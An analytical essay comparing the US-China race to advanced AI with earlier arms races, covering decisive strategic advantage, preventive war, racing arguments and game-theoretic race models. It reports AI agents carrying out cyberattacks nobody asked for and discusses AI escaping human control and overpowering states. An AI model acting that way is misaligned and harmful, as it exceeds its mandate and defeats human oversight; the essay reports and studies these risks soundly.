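# The race to advanced AI and the arms races before and after 1939: decisive advantage, war and restraint

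## What the comparison claims, and where the AI race stands

The race to advanced AI is a competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to develop artificial intelligence that matches and then far exceeds people at intellectual work. Many writers compare it with the arms races of the twentieth century, in which rival states built up military power quickly, each partly in response to the other. In their view, two powers face each other, a new technology may settle which of them dominates the world, and each fears coming second. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the worry that the first to develop such AI could gain "a strategic and permanent advantage". Some conclude that the United States must win. Others think that racing makes war, or the loss of human control over AI, more likely. A third group doubts that the two countries are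 running the same race.

### What a decisive lead would be

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the prize for winning the race its usual name, decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition, "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Advocates of racing tend to use other terms. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts "a decisive economic and military advantage" in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. Mateusz treats all of these as one idea, which seems hasty, because the United States had military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and, by Mateusz's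 own account, failed in all three.

Arguments about the race often fail to separate how large a lead is, how long it lasts and whether its holder would use it. Bostrom's definition covers only the size, for which it sets a very high bar. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that the advantage is relative, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice now. Dominating others may also be much harder than threatening to destroy them. Several states can already threaten destruction with nuclear weapons, but none of them dominates the rest. For an AI project, the relevant measure is its lead over the next best project. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, reports that the leader was a few months to a few years ahead in some of his historical examples.

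The definition sets no minimum duration. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter one, under which the holder must also be able "to sustain that position indefinitely". Bostrom (2005) described how this might happen in *What is a Singleton?*, well before he coined the term. He suggested that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. The result might be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might then last forever. To make its advantage permanent, then, the leader has to use it to hold everyone else back. Otherwise even an enormous lead can be brief, like the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted four years.

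KatjaGrace's summary shows that Bostrom asks separately whether the holder of a decisive advantage would use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recalls that the United States could in theory have used its nuclear monopoly to make itself an unchallengeable world government, but did not. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of the idea, instead includes "plausible political will" in the definition. On that view, a weapon that would kill 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, because no democracy would use it. This makes some sense, but it obscures whether a state that could dominate a rival would choose to, which is what the rival's government would most want to know.

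### How AI might produce one

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all such work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The boundaries are vague. A few researchers say AGI has already arrived, and according to The Dispatch's article, nobody knows how to define it.

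The step from one to the other matters most for the race. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same in turn. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that would follow if AI did the research that improves AI. Better AI could speed up the design and production of computer chips as well as the writing of software, so hardware improvements could contribute too. Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages are arguably visible already in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. They also report that sceptics reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

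The speed of this process can affect who dominates whom, because the same lead in time produces a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose two projects follow exactly the same path, one six months behind the other, and capability (on whatever scale counts) doubles at a steady interval. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then 2^(lead time / doubling time). If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

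*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* draws the same contrast between a "fast takeoff" over hours or weeks and a "slow takeoff" over months or years. Because today's models need long training runs, its author expects a slow takeoff, with several projects advancing together and none far ahead. The arithmetic also assumes that the six-month figure stays fixed, but leaked secrets could shorten it.

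### Why coming second frightens states

If rival governments come to believe some of this, each has a reason to build faster for its own safety, which makes the other less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which both sides arm though neither wants war. AI may worsen it because AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues expect the two sides to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, and say both might enter a war expecting to win.

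Reassurance is difficult because of what theorists call the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. If Washington promised today to leave China's government alone whatever American AI could do later, Beijing would have two reasons to discount the promise, according to Patell and Guest. The gains from breaking it might one day far exceed any penalty that looks serious now, and the people in charge, or their aims, might have changed by then. Making the promise sincerely does little to solve either problem. The commitment problem shrinks if the rival expects the advantage to be temporary, because the promise then has to hold only until the balance shifts again.

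A state that doubts such promises might attack while it still can. Preventive war is war begun now because the balance of power is expected to be worse later, as when a government bombs a rival's data centres because it expects to be at the rival's mercy in three years. A pre-emptive attack is launched in the belief that the enemy is about to strike, for example that its missiles are about to leave their silos. Writers on AI often blur the two. Mateusz describes a possible Chinese strike to keep the United States from acquiring a decisive advantage as "pre-emptive", and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses both words for the proposals, in the late 1940s and early 1950s, to attack the Soviet Union while America was still ahead. Both cases are preventive. The distinction matters in practice because a state contemplating preventive war usually has time to try something else.

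Nuclear weapons make a decisive lead harder to gain. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. No lead over such a state is decisive unless the leader can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept, which Patell and Guest regard as a demanding technical condition. Missile submarines are a large part of the difficulty because they are so hard to find. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade of work would then yield a century's worth of progress, and the newest American submarines would face detection methods their designers had not expected within the boats' working lives. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. But a government could become nervous about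 its submarines without being sure that they can be found, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

### Which past races, and what is supposed to be alike

Most of the history in this comparison comes from three episodes. In one of them, Germany rebuilt its armed forces in the 1930s, its neighbours rearmed in turn, and a general war followed in 1939. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports expert warnings that some AI-related attacks could create conditions like those before both world wars.

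During the Second World War, American and British scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. According to *Are you really in a race?*, fear of a German monopoly drove the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, until Germany surrendered. But Germany had no serious programme. Its leaders had considered rushing to build a bomb and decided against it, partly because they expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war.

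The Cold War is the most common reference point. Pruet and colleagues think its opening years may be the closest historical parallel to the present. The historian Niall Ferguson prefers the late 1950s and early 1960s, which he uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) to argue for a new détente built on AI arms control. American politicians have also invoked that period. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong language model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite launched in 1957 (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*).

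These episodes ended very differently. One led into a world war, one produced an atomic bomb that the feared opponent had never seriously competed to build, and one lasted for decades without direct war between the superpowers. Calling the AI race an arms race therefore does not by itself predict how it will end. It is more useful to ask three separate questions.

The AI race looks similar in many ways to earlier arms races, with rivals who respond to each other, distrust each other's promises and cannot see clearly what the other has, but there are real differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the comparison, finds that traditional methods of verifying arms control work poorly for AI, because it consists largely of software and has civilian as well as military uses. Some researchers have concluded that governments would do better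 to monitor the computing hardware.

Advanced AI would be a more general prize than the atomic bomb, which was a weapon. It would be a means of doing research, running an economy and fighting, and its strongest advocates expect more from it than any weapon has delivered. It is less clear how AI would deliver this. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small edge in the best model turns into military domination. The winner might also be unable to control the AI it had built. Rendall and colleagues treat the loss of human control to superintelligent AI as the one danger of this race that earlier arms races did not have.

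A similar structure or a similar prize does not guarantee a similar outcome. Mateusz considers a race in which both countries pursue a decisive advantage that turns out to be beyond reach. They might then settle into a stand-off much like the Cold War, with proxy wars and a standing risk of escalation, even though the advantage they pursued was nothing like a nuclear arsenal. If a decisive advantage were within reach, the Cold War would be a poor guide to how the race ends, because retaliation would no longer deter the leader. The nuclear record is also weak evidence for any forecast. The 2025 review repeats earlier researchers' warning that it amounts to a sample of one.

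### The competitors in December 2026

American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind.

Companies are building advanced AI, so Ferguson counts two races, one among roughly five firms and the other between the two superpowers. The US government has not set up the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI that a congressional commission recommended in 2024. It has bought AI for military use from the leading companies and declined to create a regulator for them, and in September President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's aims are less clear. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and the two countries' presidents now discuss AI at their summits. Observers abroad may also see less of a distinction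 between company and state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts repeatedly took AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, although a private firm had built it.

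## The case for getting to advanced AI first

Advocates of racing seldom set out every step of their argument. In full, it has four premises:

1. A large enough lead in AI would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Some state will gain that advantage, because no agreement to hold back would last.
3. A rival's victory (in practice, China's) would be much worse than an American one and very hard to reverse.
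4. Racing raises America's chance of winning by enough to justify the risk it adds.

The fourth premise compares two changes in probability. Racing lowers the chance that the rival wins, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe such as losing control of the AI. It is worth doing if

(fall in chance of rival victory) × (harm of rival victory) > (rise in chance of catastrophe) × (harm of catastrophe).

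Suppose, using invented figures, that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points and adds 5 points to the chance of losing control of AI. Racing is then worthwhile only if losing control would be less than four times as bad as a Chinese victory. Someone who accepted these figures and the first three premises could still oppose racing, for example because they expected loss of control to mean human extinction.

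### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner defended all four premises in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main evidence for the first is the Gulf War of 1991. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, in areas such as guided munitions and sensors. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated researchers could do decades of military research very quickly. In a fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

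Aschenbrenner expects this advantage to hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. The Gulf War gives little support to this part of the case, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also had its superior equipment already, whereas Aschenbrenner has to assume that AI's designs would be turned into large numbers of working weapons within a few years. He acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow this.

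On the second premise, Aschenbrenner argues that China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its technology. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he considered security at American AI companies so poor that China could take their key algorithms. He also thinks a treaty would fail, because a state that secretly got a few months ahead in AI might gain a decisive advantage. Cheating would have gained the superpowers little when they cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, since each kept thousands of weapons. The second premise therefore depends on the first, because if a lead of a few months matters less than he believes, states gain less by cheating and a treaty is easier to keep.

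Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese victory would be hard to reverse because AI could remove the usual threats to a dictator by replacing soldiers and police, who can turn against a ruler, with robots programmed to obey. He admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend. His case rests on trust in political systems that can correct their mistakes, rather than on American values being right. But he also says that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. The third premise therefore depends on American institutions being able to restrain an American winner, who might also have an obedient robot army.

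His most distinctive claim is that a large enough lead would give the United States time to be cautious. With a lead of only two months, it would have to rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China. But with two years, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

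The deal runs into the commitment problem, because Washington would make its promise just as it was becoming strong enough to break it. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which states gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. But that is a poor precedent for persuading a great power to accept permanent inferiority, because the 1968 treaty let the Soviet Union and China, America's main rivals, keep the bombs they already had.

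### The argument in Washington

Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, used a version of the argument to call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give AI projects the highest priority for scarce defence supplies. The plan would give the state a large role in a race that companies were running.

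The Trump administration preferred to help the companies move faster. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aimed to cut regulation, speed up the building of data centres and export American AI to allies. In the plan, the administration predicted that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That is a good reason to compete, but it is a much weaker claim than the first premise. A country that loses a contest over standards can still defend itself and try again, so winning that contest would not justify nearly the same risks.

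By September 2026 senior officials were describing much higher stakes. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and that there would be "no day after tomorrow". Bessent was asserting the third premise in its strongest form, that defeat would be final.

President Trump made his case a few days later, after Dario Amodei had called for slower development. Trump said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, and he argued that winning would itself help with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In a social media post that named Amodei, he argued that China would gain most from a slowdown. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (quoted in *Trump tells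 Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day he presented an accord with the technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and its signatories include six company leaders, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

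Trump did not explain how winning would reduce the risks. Aschenbrenner argued that the leader could slow down at the dangerous moment without losing the lead. Trump treats slowing down as the way to lose, so his version of the argument includes no point at which the leader would use the lead to improve safety.

### Amodei's move towards a slower pace

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei favoured an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would scale up AI quickly, secure its own supply of chips and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use the resulting military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until even its opponents preferred to join. His plan gave more weight than Aschenbrenner's to bringing other countries in.

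He still wanted to keep the lead two years later, but he had changed his mind about speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He now proposed three steps:

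- AI companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

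Amodei's view of China hardly changed. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He concluded that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead allowed. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 as Anthropic delayed its next big training run, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

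Amodei therefore accepts most of the case for racing but rejects full speed as too dangerous. He gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". This fits badly with the rest of his essay, since the incident that alarmed him involved an American company's agents, and he reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. His argument has to rest mostly on the second reason, that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

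### Kreps's case for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a reason for speed that does not depend on winning the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes her argument alongside opposing views on whether fast development is dangerous. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that reaching AGI sooner would shorten it. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate how a rival might read a blockade or a round of sanctions. If their forecasts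 even partly agreed, there would be less room for misunderstanding.

This works only if governments can follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the scale of training runs. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may suffer for it, and that China might prefer secrecy. A state seeking a decisive lead also has a motive to hide how close it is to getting one. Kreps wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and explicitly rejects treating it as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first, so her argument is of limited use to those who want America to win.

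Her timeline also looks doubtful. She assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of ambiguity that faster development could shorten. Miles Brundage, who argues in the same collection that unrestrained competition is the danger, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then looks much closer to his forecast. If he is right, faster development could shorten the period of ambiguity only a little, and governments have less time to build the transparency she requires.

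### Whether a lead buys safety and control

The weakest part of the case for racing is the claim that having the best models leads to being safe and staying in charge. Chinese developers are only some months behind, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If democracies can slow only by the length of their lead, they cannot get that much time unless the lead grows or China slows down too. Amodei seeks to widen the lead through chip controls and to slow China through coordination with Beijing, but each makes the other harder. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed his essay as a Cold War script.

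Others doubt that even two years would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, so some deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as America could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because nobody can say whether a two-year lead is enough without some idea of how hard alignment is.

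The best reply is that the American lead should be measured in computing power rather than months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts that advantage at nine to one. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips act as extra researchers and allow more experiments at once. The United States could then slow down for a while and still expect to stay ahead. Computing power also seems a more secure advantage than a few months of know-how, since a spy can steal a model but not the data centres needed to run it at scale.

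Parrack acknowledges that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If the United States had nine times as much computing power as China but split it equally among five companies, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. The American advantage also depends on effective export controls.

Supporters of racing disagree about what winning means. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win, either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the freely downloadable model on which everyone else builds. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. But he also says China already leads in downloadable models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months. Such a lead brings influence, but it is hard to see how it would make anyone's defeat permanent.

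Bauschard objects that a better model does not produce drones by itself. A country still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories. He would take seriously a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could not detect or repair, but he gives little weight to leaderboard rankings.

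He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming, when he turns to China, that the same systems will obey states. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and treats military domination as the danger if they do not. Still, the objection shows that the case for racing depends on two conditions. The AI must be powerful enough to overcome a nuclear-armed state, and the winner must still be able to control it, since otherwise an American victory would be no better than a Chinese one.

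Bauschard nevertheless accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs defences against whatever China builds. A government can agree without believing that a decisive advantage is possible. This reasoning supports keeping up with China, which is a much smaller aim than winning and justifies much less risk.

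## The case that racing defeats its own purpose, and the models behind it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that whatever makes superintelligence so valuable also makes the race to build it so dangerous. They are replying to supporters of racing, who often admit that it is dangerous but argue that losing would be worse. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. There would be little reason to race without these assumptions, but they argue that the same assumptions make a race likely to end in war, in loss of control of the AI or in unchecked power at home. Even the winner could therefore lose what it set out to protect.

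Their argument applies only to a race for superintelligence. They treat staying ahead of China in technology in general as a separate policy, so someone who only wants America to keep up could accept their whole argument.

### Three dangers that come with the prize

If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by force if necessary. Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. America might try to keep its progress secret, but it could hardly hide the data centres, the electricity use and the supply chains. Or China might think its own chances of winning the race were good enough to make war unnecessary, but that would require a very close race,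 in which neither side could spare time for safety. Preventing espionage would also add to the risk of war, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not keep up by stealing American models.

A country with a reason to attack may still decide not to. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless.

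Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI can give a country a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both more likely and more harmful, though they take no view on how likely loss of control is in general. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it stopped obeying. The advantage is unlikely to be decisive unless the AI improves very fast, because otherwise rivals have time to catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves developers little time to check whether the methods that controlled one model still work on the next. This seems the strongest part of the argument because it applies to Aschenbrenner's own scenario, where if a lead of a few months is enough, the leader has only those months to make its AI safe.

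The third danger remains even if the AI obeys. The company, official or agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China. But superintelligence would concentrate power, and American democracy depends on dividing it. An AI that protected the constitution would have to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should. A hurried, secret project would leave little time or public debate for working out how to build one.

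Rendall and colleagues give a slightly different list of risks. It includes war and loss of control, but begins with the simpler risk that the United States might lose the race. They also question whether an American government would use a large lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan also works only if China either accepts American terms or loses a war without doing more damage than America could bear.

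### What haste does to safety research

Safety researchers learn most from powerful models, so slowing AI development may also slow their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept this possibility but reply that alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they consider. People could still use an obedient AI to seize power, or start a war to stop a rival's project. Rapid change might cause one breakdown after another until society could not recover, and competition might lead people to hand control to AI gradually. Defences against these dangers include laws, treaties and institutions, which AI cannot speed up nearly as much as it can speed up research.

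Critics of racing also point out that a safety test is of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails it, and much safety research consists of such tests. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

However, slowing down also gives the danger from AI models in use more time to accumulate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this danger, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model. In the paper, the period of rapid progress lasts 18 months at full speed. If the danger from models in use stayed at 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe over that period would be about 16%, and halving the speed would raise it to about 30%. A slowdown would reduce this danger only if the extra safety research cut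 the monthly risk by more than half. That may well be possible, but it depends on developers using the extra time well.

A harder objection is that most of these dangers exist even if China races alone. A Chinese AI that escaped control would threaten Americans too. If China will race whatever the United States does, an American race might add only a little to the danger while making a Chinese victory much less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country's racing gives the other a reason to race. Their case therefore depends on how each side responds to the other, which several researchers have tried to model.

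### How a permanent prize erodes caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later ones draw on. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the result is a disaster.

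A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The trailing team can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the size of the lead. It will do so as long as winning unsafely is better than losing, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. The cuts stop when winning unsafely would be no better for the trailing team than losing. At that point

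leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. To overtake, the trailing team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3. Winning at that level is worth 0.3 to it. Losing is also worth 0.3 (a 50% chance that the leader's AI works, times 0.6), so it has no reason to try. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The trailing team never wins in this version of the model, but the leader still cuts safety because the trailing team would otherwise take the risks needed to overtake it.

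A permanent prize pushes enmity towards 1, because the loser has no later chance to recover. Suppose a government cares about the next hundred years, and regards each year at its rival's mercy as worthless and every other year as good as victory. If defeat would last 20 years, the government's enmity is 0.2, and a rival with a lead of 0.2 can choose total safety. With the same technology and the same lead, the rival's safety falls to 0.5 if defeat would last 40 years, and to 0.2 if it would last the whole century.

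The formula also supports one argument for racing, Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead. At an enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%, and a lead of 1 would remove it. But a lead of 1 is very large, equal to everything a team could gain by abandoning its precautions. The model also takes each team's capability as given, so it leaves out what a rival might do while the leader is still building its lead, which is when Katzke and Futerman expect an attack.

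Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own capability, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the chance is 67%. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster to zero without information and to about 42% with it. The finding that information can increase the danger is a problem for Kreps's proposal that governments follow each other's progress towards AGI. It is less of a problem for arms control, where inspectors mainly have to establish that a state is holding back.

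More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. With five teams instead of two, and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80% even when the teams have no information. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that when developers disagree on what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

The danger is smaller if skill counts for more than cutting corners on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, explains that when capabilities can be higher, a firm is likely to give up a smaller share of its score to reach a given level of safety, so it gains less by being reckless.

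### Two games, and the trust they require

Much of the later debate concerns the simpler choice between racing and holding back. Many supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, see a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if both hold back, but races if it expects the other to. The tables use Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers. In each cell, the first number is the state's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

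Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Trust dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), which is more for every value of p. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if 5p > 2p + 1, so a state should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is more than one-third.

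With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state needs even less confidence that its rival will hold back. They give each state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Restraint is then the better choice if p, the probability that the rival holds back, is above 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

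Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose their numbers to show the order of the outcomes, so these percentages should not be read as estimates. The order alone does not determine how much confidence a state needs. If holding back alone led to permanent defeat, worth −20 instead of 0, the order would stay the same, but a state would have to be about 91% confident. Katzke and Futerman say that the required confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. This is true if nothing else changes, but a permanent prize also makes things worse for a state that holds back alone.

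Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three values between the first table and the second. They lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. With only these two changes, a state gets 3 from either racing alone or joint restraint, so restraint is as good as racing only if the state is certain that its rival will also show restraint. The trust dilemma appears only with the third change, which raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5. They justify this by the benefits of cooperation, but supporters of racing doubt that such cooperation is possible.

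Katzke and Futerman make a better argument for the same conclusion. They argue that even a state racing alone does poorly, because it still risks war, loss of control and a coup. They also explain why a state might build superintelligence anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own AI and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build. On these figures, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision.

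### What the later models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows how one game can turn into the other. Two identical countries choose, once and at the same time, between a normal and an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. The first country gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

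A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), not counting the danger. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

Suppose two countries each value coming first at 100 and coming second at 20. Each has a 50% chance of coming first if both go at the same pace, but only 30% if it alone keeps to the normal pace. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. Suppose also that the added danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If that danger lowers the expected value for each country by 10, both accelerate. If it lowers it by 40, each does better to hold back as long as it is more than 40% confident (16 ÷ 40) that the other will.

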